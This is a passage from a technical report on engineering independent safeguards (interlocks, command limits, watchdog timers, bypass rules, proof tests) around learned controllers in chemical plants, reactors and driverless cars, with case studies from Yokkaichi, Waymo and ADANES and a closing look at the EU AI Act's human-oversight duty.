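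His examples include the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. Its builders had added zirconium plates at the bottom of the vessel late in the design, as a safety measure in case the fuel melted. In October 1966 one plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan describes three ways redundancy can backfire. An extra component can fail in a way that disables the others. People may do less because they assume somebody else is covering the danger. And an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks. A trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s gives some support to the third. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many crashes as those without, apparently because their drivers drove more aggressively.

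The earlier pressure vessel example shows how Perrow could be right about an extra layer. With an AI controller and one interlock, the vessel had 0.0004 accidents a year, of which 0.0001 came from a common cause. A second interlock might remove nearly all of the other 0.0003. But if it also caused 0.0005 accidents a year by closing a valve at the wrong moment, the total would rise to about 0.0006.

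This is a good argument against adding layers without limit, but a weaker one for removing a simple trip that engineers have understood for decades, because the AI adds far more complexity than the trip does. Someone who takes Perrow seriously might well keep the trip and leave out the AI.

Complacency is harder to dismiss, but how much it matters depends on the safeguard. The interlock in the example fails on about three demands in 1,000. If people relied on it so completely that they stopped maintaining the AI, and the AI came to mishandle all ten disturbances a year, there would still be only one accident about every 33 years. A well-maintained AI without an interlock would have one every ten years.

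A human supervisor who misses one failure in ten provides a much smaller safety margin. If the developers let the AI make ten times as many errors because somebody is watching it, that margin disappears.

### Supervisors who absorb the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), an anthropologist, introduced the term *moral crumple zone* in an article of that name. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. In both, public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design that had made those mistakes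 likely.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits her description fairly well. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but a grand jury indicted the operator the next year. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. There were grounds for blaming her, since she had been looking at her phone, but Uber's design choices had left her with almost no warning.

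Ben Green (2022) makes a related criticism of government algorithms, such as those that help decide bail or benefits. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that a nominal overseer makes a poor system look acceptable, so agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected. Most of the people in his cases have far longer to decide than a driver, so supervisors of fast machines are probably in a worse position.

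Both criticisms are correct about many human supervisors, and the five premises lead to the same conclusion, that an owner who can't show that a supervisor notices failures in time has no right to count that supervisor as protection. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that before an agency starts using an algorithm, it has to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. A plant owner could gather this evidence by injecting faults into a simulator without warning and timing the supervisor's response.

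Elish's criticism applies to an interlock only indirectly, because an interlock can't be prosecuted. Green's applies more directly than one might expect, because a company could win approval for a carelessly designed controller by pointing to the hardwired trip behind it, even if the trip covers only one of the hazards. The regulator then has to ask which hazards the trip covers and how often the controller will require it to act.

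### Removing the person or removing the device

"Replacing the old safeguards with AI" can mean that the owner removes either the person who watches or the independent device that forces a safe state.

Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *L'AIEA envisage d'accroître l'efficacité des centrales avec l'IA* reports that Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy estimated at the Vienna symposium in December 2025 that AI could reduce human involvement in running a nuclear plant to 5%. It contrasts this with a 2025 report from the International Atomic Energy Agency that treats AI strictly as an aid to human experts. Trey Lauderdale, who runs Atomic Canyon, expects people to stay involved in operating plants for a very long time, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*. These views all concern staffing, and a plant with very few operators could still keep all its automatic trips.

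Driverless cars are the best test of the distinction because Uber and Waymo made opposite choices. In Tempe, Uber kept a person in the car but switched off the Volvo's separate emergency braking. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest US robotaxi service, removed the driver but kept backup devices.

### Waymo's crash record

A *rider-only* trip has no human driver, either in the car or remotely. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an early study of such trips by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023. It found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, or about three crashes in total. With so few crashes, the true rate could have been three times as high.

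A later peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. Its human baseline came from police-reported crashes and state figures for the miles people drive. Compared with that baseline, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists, according to Human Progress. The reductions have held up as the fleet has grown. At 170 million miles, Waymo put them at 92% for pedestrians and 85% for cyclists, according to Pulse 2.0's *Waymo*.

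Waymo employees did much of this work, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published one in July 2026. Auto Service World reports that the IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in comparable areas, a rate 68% lower for Waymo. The rates for injury crashes were 0.28 and 1.49, or 81% lower for Waymo. Streetsblog USA (2026) adds that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

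The comparison depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Companies must report even trivial contacts between a driverless car and another object, while people seldom call the police about a scraped bumper. The IIHS researchers therefore read hundreds of reports and judged that only about 22% described incidents that people would normally report.

If that share applies to Waymo, its cars had about 5.8 reported incidents per million miles before the exclusions, more than the human figure. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had kept about 70% of the reports instead of 22%. An error that large seems unlikely. But Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and police reporting may explain some of that variation.

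The injury figures depend less on this judgement, since people are more likely to report a crash that hurts someone. Waymo estimates that its cars had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over more than 220 million miles to March 2026, a reduction of 82%, according to EVwire. That works out to about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.9 for human drivers. Both rates are more than twice those of the IIHS, presumably because Waymo counts more minor injuries. But the two methods give almost the same reduction, which is fairly strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people.

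Deaths are rarer than injury crashes, so a fleet must drive much farther to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. A fleet needs about two million miles without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it beats the IIHS's rate for human drivers, and Waymo now drives more than four million miles a week. But US drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that it beats them. Waymo had not driven that far by March 2026, and its cars have been present at fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. City streets also tend to have fewer deaths per mile than the national average, so a fair comparison would take even more miles.

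The human baseline includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and old cars without automatic braking. An alert driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. The federal data also leave out some harms. As The Verge pointed out, a Waymo that blocks an intersection or delays a fire engine rarely appears in them, because companies have to report only collisions.

### What remains when the driver has gone

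Waymo's *Safety Report* (2021) describes a second computer that runs in the background and can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. The car also has backup braking, steering and power. Separate collision-avoidance systems scan the road immediately ahead and behind, and slow or stop the car if the main system does not react to an object in its path.

Waymo collected its crash record with this backup equipment running, so the record is good evidence that a company can remove the driver but no evidence that it could also remove the backups. The Therac-20's record was likewise no evidence that its protective circuits could be removed, because they were in place throughout. Waymo has published little about how often its backup braking acts, so outsiders can't estimate how many crashes it has prevented. They also can't tell how far the braking depends on learned perception.

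Waymo also keeps people involved. Its remote staff respond when a car requests help deciding how to proceed, but they do not steer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and by the company's account they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation first, and so many requests arrived at once that responses were delayed, leaving cars stopped in the road and adding to the jams. Stopping normally puts a single car close to a safe state, but many stopped cars can block an ambulance. The power cut was also a common cause, because it created the same difficulty for every car in the area at once and overloaded the remote staff.

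### Hazards without a simple rule

Driverless cars also raise the most serious objection to the argument. A pressure trip compares one reading with a limit, but no instrument directly measures whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. If the protection needs a neural network to detect the hazard, engineers can't demonstrate its reliability much more convincingly than the AI's, and the premise about existing protection fails. On this view, a car company would save more lives by improving its main perception system than by adding crude devices that brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

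The record of automatic emergency braking supports part of this. Jessica Cicchino (2022) of the IIHS, in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, found about a quarter fewer pedestrian crashes among cars with pedestrian detection. She found no benefit on unlit roads at night. A safeguard that prevents one crash in four is well worth having, but it is nowhere near SIL 1, which requires success on at least nine demands in ten. (The comparison is a little harsh, because no braking system could have prevented some of those crashes.)

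Even stopping safely can depend on perception. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and, as designed, tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

The best reply is to divide the hazard into what a simple rule can detect and what it can't. A laser scanner and some geometry can detect something solid within stopping distance, as Perception Simplex did in simulation. Learned detectors can then cover what geometry misses, such as a child who is still on the pavement, provided they can only make the vehicle more cautious and can't override the geometric check. Where possible, they should use different sensors and training data from the main system. This still leaves a gap, because a child who runs out from between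 parked cars may be inside the stopping distance before any simple rule applies. For that part of the hazard, the system has to be judged by comparing its record on the road with that of a human driver.

The argument holds only partly for cars. Human drivers set a safety standard low enough for AI to meet on public roads, which weakens the premise about AI's reliability. A simple device also protects against only some of the hazards of driving. Neither point applies to a pressure vessel or a conventional reactor, where the standard is far stricter and the safety limits are mostly on temperature, pressure and power.

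### The Chinese ADANES proposal

In July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced "AI for ADANES", a plan to use AI on the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES), a type of reactor. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) mistakenly described ADANES itself as a five-layer AI system for controlling reactors throughout their lives, which makes the plan seem to go further than it does.

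The academy's Institute of Modern Physics presented the plan at a conference in Shanghai. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI road map unveiled to advance intelligent nuclear energy systems* (2026) gives the date as 17 July. The institute's own account, *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026), is a reprinted China Daily article that lists five layers: shared data infrastructure, physics-based simulation, control of physical systems, coordination of AI agents, and "continuous evolution". The layers are meant to cover design, commissioning, operation and maintenance. The article also says that the reactor's physics changes the usual safety logic, which might sound as if AI were replacing the protection system.

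The change comes from the accelerator. A conventional reactor keeps its chain reaction going by itself, and control rods hold it in balance. An accelerator-driven reactor is *subcritical*, meaning that its chain reaction dies out unless a beam of protons keeps producing fresh neutrons. Yin, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Power control of CiADS core with the intensity of the proton beam*, describe the test facility for the idea, a 10-megawatt reactor with no control rods. Each generation of neutrons is 96% as large as the one before, so one neutron from the beam leads to a total of

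1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + … = 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 neutrons

If a disturbance raised the 96% to 97%, the total would be about 33 and the power would rise by a third, but it would not run away. Switching off the beam also cuts the power very quickly. Fission power would fall to about 15% of its original level within a fraction of a millisecond, according to the standard reactor equations with the values that Yin and colleagues give. The rest fades over the next minutes, as the last delayed neutrons appear. The reactor still needs cooling after shutdown, as a conventional power reactor does.

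This physics makes it easier to show that the protection works, whatever controls the reactor. The published control design does not use AI. A conventional controller changes the beam by opening or closing an aperture, normally only to reduce power. Staff raise the power by hand because a stronger beam spreads and somebody has to readjust the magnets, but this is also a sensible division of authority. *Comprehensive design and key technologies validation of CiADS control system*, a more recent paper by He, Guo and colleagues, describes a design that keeps the accelerator, target and reactor physically and logically separate. Its lead author, He Yuan, is also the technical director of ADANES.

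The institute's demonstration accelerator already has fixed protection logic, with configurable circuits for fast shutdowns and an industrial controller for slower interlocks, according to *Design of machine protection system for CAFe facility*. *The machine protect system design and lessons for ADS deno facility* reports that the beam can damage copper parts in about 20 microseconds, so the designers chose that as the response time. They also called for several independent ways to stop the beam. A neural network that took one millisecond to respond would be 50 times too slow. The accelerator's protection system does not cover the reactor, which needs its own.

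False trips can damage an accelerator-driven reactor, because each interruption of the beam suddenly cools the fuel and structures, and repeated shocks can crack them. This is one reason these reactors have the "stringent beam availability requirement" that Bouly emphasises in *Accelerator driven systems*. The institute's engineers therefore added a layer that tries to restore the beam in less than a second. An AI that predicted and prevented beam faults could be very useful even without the power to block a trip.

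Nothing in the published accounts suggests that AI will replace the protection system, but they include no commitment to keep it independent. The wording about control is also vague. The English article refers to "physical-system control", while the Chinese text in Sun and Zheng (2026), *我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发*, has a phrase closer to "controllability of the physical world", which need not mean that AI commands the equipment. There is still time to settle this. No commercial reactor of the type exists, and DonanımHaber's *Çin, dünyanın ilk hızlandırıcılı nükleer reaktörünü devreye almaya hazırlanıyor* reports that the test facility, under construction since 2021, is due for completion in 2027.

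Two of the five layers deserve close attention during licensing. "Continuous evolution" would keep changing the AI, so its operating record would keep losing value as evidence. If the shared data infrastructure also supplied the protection system, one corrupted measurement could make both the AI and the beam trip respond incorrectly.

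## Building and maintaining the constraints

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, already has to deal with shared equipment and a changing AI. A learned model first took control of part of a distillation column there in January 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR, which owned the plant when the project began, ran the first trial with Yokogawa, the maker of the plant's control system. ENEOS Materials now owns the plant.

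### The Yokkaichi column

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling point, which is difficult at Yokkaichi because the boiling points are close together. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level, and the plant saves steam by heating the column with as much waste heat as possible. These aims conflict, and rain or snow can upset the balance. Conventional controllers had not managed to maintain that balance, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored account of a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials. The team picked the column because conventional control had failed there, and left alone the conventional controllers that already worked well.

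The AI that took over those two valves used FKDPP, a reinforcement learning algorithm from Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, and learned on a simulator in about 30 trials, as Chemical Processing reported. Yokogawa (2022) describes the checks that followed. The team tested the model against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, then ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators entered the settings they accepted into the control system by hand. The AI got direct control only after that, and it ran the valves for 35 days (840 hours) with no manual takeover and no off-specification product.

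"The AI model was never the only safety barrier", Sakura said. The plant kept its alarms, interlocks and emergency shutoff devices, and the operators could stop the AI at any time. The team also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

It is less clear how much of that protection was independent. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement defines an interlock as a mechanism that prevents startup unless certain conditions are met, which describes only a permissive. The announcement mentions both separate safety equipment and interlock functions inside the ordinary control system, but does not specify which of these guards the column. HSE would not count the latter as protection.

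JSR and Yokogawa measured the results themselves. After almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the AI, which used 40% less steam than manual control. That figure covers only the steam previously used to hold the liquid level. A Yokogawa vice president said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that the company had also checked the model against Japanese government guidelines. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the Yokogawa manager who proposed the trial and the JSR manager he approached had both sat on a committee that wrote such guidelines, which suggests expertise but doesn't make the check independent.

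By 2026 the AI had run for more than four years without what Sakura called model-related problems. A company would be unlikely to keep a poor controller in routine production that long, so this is good evidence that the AI does its daily job. It is much weaker evidence about rare dangerous errors. By the 3/n rule, four years without a dangerous error are still compatible with a rate as high as 0.75 a year, and that bound assumes the AI did not change.

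### Later deployments

*Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, October 2025) reported that several coordinated FKDPP models were directly controlling a unit that strips acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. The models again relied on the plant's existing safety functions. The companies claimed savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, but the detailed evaluation was still under way.

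AI control is also becoming an ordinary product feature. From 19 November 2026, Yokogawa's CENTUM control system includes AI functions as standard, according to the company's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary on a French news site that uses AI agents to write its articles. Many more plants could therefore soon face the same decisions as Yokkaichi.

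Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, has been more cautious. Its AI models recommend settings for a similar distillation process, and operators review them before changing anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reported that daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after operators got a new dashboard. Evonik is now working on sending the models' results to the control system automatically.

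### From hazard analysis to a required reliability

Before building the constraints, engineers need a list of what could go wrong. The usual method in the process industries is a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen with more flow than intended, less flow, no flow and so on. For an AI controller, the team should ask the same about each command and add cases such as a command that freezes or swings back and forth. It should also study combinations of commands, since varying one valve at a time could miss a hazard that arises only from two together. Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that the AI can work the two valves at the same time, which a person cannot do, and that it sometimes moves them in ways no human would think of.

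The Japanese government's revised guideline on assessing the reliability of AI in plants clarifies how that assessment relates to a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The reliability assessment gives some idea of how often the AI will send a bad command, while the HAZOP works out what that command would do to the plant.

For each serious hazard, engineers then do a *layers-of-protection analysis*. They estimate how often something starts a sequence of events that could lead to an accident, multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails, and compare the result with a target. A safeguard counts only if it can prevent the accident by itself and does not depend on whatever started the sequence or on another safeguard in the calculation.

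In an invented example, too much steam could raise the pressure in a column until it bursts. The owner will accept a burst at most once in 100,000 years. The controller overheats the column once in ten years on average. An alarm then sounds, and the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten. A relief valve, which opens mechanically at high pressure, fails one time in 100. These figures determine how reliable the remaining safeguard, an interlock that shuts off the steam, has to be.

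| | Alarm independent of the AI | AI also feeds the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating events per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the alarm response fails | 0.1 | 1 (no credit) |
| Probability that the relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bursts per year without the interlock | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Target | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Interlock may fail at most | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 100 |

In the right-hand column of the table, the AI supplies the reading that triggers the alarm. If the AI gets the pressure wrong and overheats the vessel as a result, the alarm doesn't sound and the operator has no warning to respond to. The interlock therefore has to be ten times more reliable, even though the AI controls the vessel no worse than before.

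An owner can lose the alarm credit by accident. According to Le Fil IA, the new CENTUM version includes a learned estimator that calculates a concentration or product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. This is useful where direct measurement is slow or expensive. But if an engineer later connects an alarm to the estimate, the alarm depends on a learned component and on the same instruments as the controller.

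The 0.1 in the first row needs a justification too. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 does not let engineers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than about once in 11 years, so 0.1 is a conventional figure backed by long industrial experience. A learned controller has no such history. An engineer who used 0.75 a year, the highest rate that four years without a dangerous failure do not rule out, would need an interlock that fails at most one time in 75, or one in 750 if the AI also feeds the alarm. That rate is probably far above the true one, but it is a reason to buy a better interlock than the table requires.

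The target also applies to all causes combined. If cooling failures overheat the column as often as the controller does, the interlock's probability of failing when needed has to be halved.

### Separate sensors, logic and valves

The interlock's reliability figure holds only if the interlock stays independent of the controller all the way from the column to the steam pipe. It needs its own pressure sensor and its own connection to the vessel, because a blocked connection can trap an old pressure and make every sensor attached to it give a false reading. This is a real concern with butadiene, which can form a solid polymer that plugs pipework, including the inlet of a relief valve.

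The logic should run on separate equipment. A Yokogawa brochure for the CENTUM line describes a safety controller that is separate from the process controller and meets SIL 3. That rating covers only the controller, and a cheap final valve can still reduce the complete function to SIL 1.

The interlock should close a second valve on the steam pipe, separate from the control valve. The column may be overheating because the control valve has stuck open, and an interlock that relied on the same valve could not then stop the flow. Designers are most tempted to share this component, because a second valve is expensive and the control valve can already shut off the steam.

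The AI can still read the interlock's sensor, as long as it can't write anything back. Comparing the two pressure readings helps catch a drifting sensor before anyone needs it, because the difference between the readings grows as the sensor drifts.

Where the AI runs affects what it shares with the rest of the control system. In the 2022 trial, it apparently ran outside the process controller and exchanged data through an interface package. According to Le Fil IA, the new version runs inside the controller that handles the conventional loops. This is simpler for the operators, who can follow the AI on their usual screens, but one hardware fault could now stop both the AI and the controller that is supposed to take over from it. The interlock should be unaffected if it has its own logic.

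### Limits on commands

*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, includes a scheme in which fixed logic can overwrite or correct the AI's output before it is used. Sakura also described rule-based limits on the Yokkaichi AI.

The simplest constraints limit the size of a command and how fast it may change. In the invented column, fixed logic might keep the AI's steam valve between 30% and 60% open and let it open by at most two percentage points a minute. If the AI commanded full steam with the valve at 40%, the valve would take ten minutes to reach 60% and would stop there. That might give an operator time to respond, which an instant change would not. The logic could let the AI close the valve faster, provided a sudden loss of heat does no harm.

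These limits belong in the conventional controller, after the AI, where retraining cannot change them. For the worst hazards, engineers can add a physical limit, such as a plate with a narrow opening that restricts the flow in the steam pipe even when the valve is fully open. The plate can count as separate protection if it keeps the column safe at full flow. The software limits reduce the number of demands on the safety system, but they don't count as separate protection because they share the control system's hardware.

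Limits on each command still allow slow drift and bad combinations, such as more steam and less outflow with both valves inside their permitted ranges. A third rule can therefore apply to the column's condition. The Yokkaichi model keeps the level within about 5% of its target, so a rule for a similar column might take control away from the AI when the level is off by 10%, well before any alarm.

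### A silent controller and what replaces it

If the AI's computer crashes, its last command may stay in the control system's memory and look normal. Engineers guard against this with a *watchdog timer*. The AI sends a different number with each command, and the conventional controller restarts a countdown whenever the number changes. If the countdown reaches zero, the controller stops using the AI's commands and raises an alarm.

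The watchdog's countdown has to be shorter than the time a frozen command could take to do harm. If the level can drift by 1% a minute and the column can tolerate a 10% deviation, a two-minute countdown leaves roughly eight minutes for an operator or another system to take over. But a watchdog detects only that the AI has stopped sending new numbers. An AI that has received the same frozen pressure reading for an hour will keep sending new numbers with useless commands, so the controller should also check the age of the AI's inputs.

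Deciding what takes over from the AI is harder. A conventional controller should start from the valves' current positions, since jumping to its own settings could upset the column during the transfer. In a Simplex arrangement, the controller would also have to be able to recover the column from whatever state the AI had left it in.

Switching off the AI poses a particular difficulty at Yokkaichi because operators would have to adjust the two valves by hand every 15 minutes, as they did before 2022. Staff told Yokogawa that "we can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation", meaning the ordinary control system, but the company chose this column because that system could not control the valves automatically. Operators can probably still do the job by hand, but Bainbridge's warning about unused skills applies, and will apply more strongly as people who ran the column that way retire.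 An owner could switch the AI off for one shift a month to keep everyone in practice. The owner also has to keep enough operators on shift to do the extra work, although reducing their workload was one of the reasons for buying the AI.

### Authority in stages

The stages at Yokkaichi are a good model for other projects. A learned controller can begin in simulation, then run on live data without any connection to the valves, so that engineers can compare its commands with what the operators did. It can then advise the operators before it takes control. When it does take control, it can start with narrow limits and in daytime, when more engineers are on site. At Fadhili, the companies added one section of the unit at a time until the AI controlled the core process.

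In the advisory stage, operators enter only the settings they accept, so the rejected ones, which are the most likely to be dangerous, are never tested. Each rejection is therefore worth investigating, and some will turn out to be good ideas that looked strange. During the 35-day trial, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was adjusting the valves in ways they had not thought of. The AI's actions on those occasions seem to have been right, or at least harmless.

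If it is safe to stop the AI, the operator should stop it first and phone afterwards. An operator who has to phone someone for permission has less authority than the safety documents suggest. Managers have to make sure that nobody is punished for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

Staging also can't replace the interlock. By the 3/n rule, six months without a dangerous error is compatible with a rate of six a year, and showing a rate below the table's 0.1 a year would take 30 years without one. Staging is much better at exposing frequent faults, such as a misread instrument or a poorly designed reward, which are the faults a new controller is most likely to have.

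### Proof tests

Technicians look for hidden faults in an interlock with a *proof test*, in which they simulate a demand and check that the interlock responds. If dangerous hidden faults occur at a rate λ per year and the tests are T years apart, each lasts for half the interval on average, so

probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

The invented column's interlock has three parts. With the failure rates below, the valve accounts for most of the total.

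| Part | Hidden dangerous faults | Tested once a year | Tested every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | One in 200 years | 0.0025 | 0.00125 |
| Logic | One in 2,000 years | 0.00025 | 0.000125 |
| Steam shutoff valve | One in 50 years | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Complete interlock | | 0.01275 | 0.0064 |

Connecting the alarm through the AI can add years of maintenance work, because the interlock then has to be more reliable. If the alarm is independent of the AI, the interlock is allowed to fail up to one time in ten, and a test every four years would be plenty. The limit drops to one in 100 if the AI feeds the alarm. Annual tests fall just short of that, so the owner has to test every six months or fit a second shutoff valve.

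The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. A technician who sees the valve's stem move may not find out whether the valve still seals. If the annual test finds only 80% of valve faults, and the rest stay hidden until the plant replaces the valve after ten years, the valve's failure probability is

0.8 × 0.02 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.028

The complete interlock then fails about one time in 32, which is three times the limit, even though its certificates show a pass on every test. A good test therefore starts at the sensor and ends by checking that the steam has stopped.

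Many continuous plants can test an interlock only during a shutdown. If an AI runs a column so steadily that the owner lengthens the time between shutdowns from one year to two, the interlock's failure probability doubles. Engineers should recalculate that probability before the owner changes the schedule.

### Bypasses

Technicians sometimes have to disable an interlock temporarily, for example to replace its sensor while the plant is running. This is called a *bypass*, and while it lasts, the interlock's probability of failure is one.

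With a test every six months, the interlock in the example already uses 0.0064 of the 0.01 it is allowed, which leaves room for about 32 hours of bypass a year. If a technician disables the interlock on a Friday afternoon and forgets to restore it until Monday morning, it is bypassed for about twice that long.

Plants require someone other than the person doing the work to authorise an interlock bypass, and they set a time for it to end. The control room should display the bypass continuously, which would have prevented the hidden override that the NRC described in 1978. When the time is up, the system can restore the interlock automatically, unless an unfinished repair would cause a false trip. In that case, it should sound an alarm and require someone to decide whether to restore the interlock. Technicians should retest the interlock once it is restored, because reconnecting it wrongly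 is a common way to disable it.

An AI controller should have no means of setting or extending a bypass. The column also needs other protection while its interlock is bypassed. Without the interlock, the column where the AI feeds the alarm would have a burst rate of 0.001 a year, 100 times the target. During the bypass, the owner can either take the AI off control or narrow its command limits, and also post an operator with no other job at the steam valve. Taking the AI off is usually simplest, but narrower limits may be safer where manual control causes more upsets than the AI does.

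### Retraining and other changes

Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the Yokkaichi model changed after a maintenance shutdown. In 2023 the company announced that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. In a later customer story, it said that a new version with "even higher stability" started in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. Both accounts could be true if the old model would still have worked, or if the companies counted the revision as the same model. An assessor would want to know whether the model changed, because the 35-day trial may be evidence about a version that no longer runs the column.

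The same plant staff said they were building another model and would go back to the current one if the new one did not work. Keeping the old version ready is sensible, but it is a safe fallback only if the plant has not changed much since that version last ran. Engineers should check it against recent data before relying on it.

The owner should treat a retrained model as a modification to the plant, just like a new valve. An engineer can run the old and new versions on the same recorded data and examine every case where their commands differ, starting with past upsets and near misses. The new version then goes through a shorter repeat of the trial without control of the plant. Someone also has to confirm that its inputs and outputs are unchanged, because retraining may add a sensor that the alarm depends on without anyone noticing.

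The fixed limits and the interlock make this practical. They lie outside the model, so their own tests remain valid after retraining, and a bad new version can do only what the limits allow. However, the estimate of how often the AI creates a demand on the interlock may not hold for the new version. During its first few weeks, engineers should count how often the new version hits a command limit or strays from its target, and compare the results with the old version's. They should do the same when the plant changes but the model does not, for example after a switch to a different feedstock.

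### The Triton attack

The probabilities so far cover equipment that breaks or was badly designed, not deliberate attacks. In 2017, attackers targeted the protection system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They moved through the plant's networks to a computer that engineers used to program its Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers. From there they installed malware, later named Triton, that could alter the controllers' behaviour. The controllers had a key switch to prevent changes to their programs, but it was reportedly set to allow them.

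In August 2017 a mistake by the attackers caused some of the controllers to detect an inconsistency in their own processors and trip, which shut down part of the plant safely and led to an investigation. An earlier shutdown in June had not aroused suspicion, reportedly because engineers took it for an equipment fault. The security company FireEye described the software publicly that December, and in 2022 the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of an employee of a Russian research institute. Nobody was hurt, but if the attack had worked as its makers probably intended, the controllers could have appeared to work normally while failing to respond to dangerous pressure.

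In the hypothetical column, an attacker who controlled the AI, the alarm and the interlock could start the sequence and disable both the alarm and the interlock. That would leave only the relief valve, which fails one time in 100. The column would then meet its target of one burst in 100,000 years only if such attacks succeeded less than once in 1,000 years. Nobody can show that, because attackers choose their targets and learn from failure. A SIL 3 certificate would not show it either, because it covers random faults and design errors in the program the manufacturer approved, not a program substituted by an attacker.

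This is a good argument for keeping at least one safeguard that no computer can alter. The relief valve is already one. A pressure switch that cuts power to the steam valve through plain wiring would be another, and is cheap enough for a single critical limit. One drawback of hardwired logic is that it cannot check itself for faults as a programmable controller does, so technicians have to test it more often. Many plants have too many trips to wire them all this way, so it makes sense to choose the few whose failure could kill people.

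Programmable interlocks can be much harder to attack than the Saudi plant's were. Owners can keep the key switch locked, set an alarm to sound if anyone turns it, and regularly compare the running program with an approved copy. The computer that programs the interlock should have no connection to the office network or to the AI.

An AI controller makes this last rule harder to keep, because developers want to send plant data out for retraining and bring new models back in. Joint government guidance from December 2025 on AI in industrial control also addresses this risk. Someone can carry a new model in by hand after checking that it is the version the engineers approved, and data can leave through a one-way link, as at PUR-1. Then even a corrupted model can move only the two valves the AI controls, within their fixed limits.

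## What laws and technical standards require

Most of the measures that protect the invented column are good engineering practice, and only some are legal duties. The existing rules call for a capable human, an independent safeguard or evidence about the AI itself, but their force varies considerably. A regulation binds everyone it covers, a technical standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract refers to it, and government guidance is usually not binding.

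### A capable human

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the broadest legal duty to keep people in charge of AI. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* traces the idea to principles that the OECD adopted in 2019. Article 14 requires developers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it isn't working properly, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. The overseer must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar.

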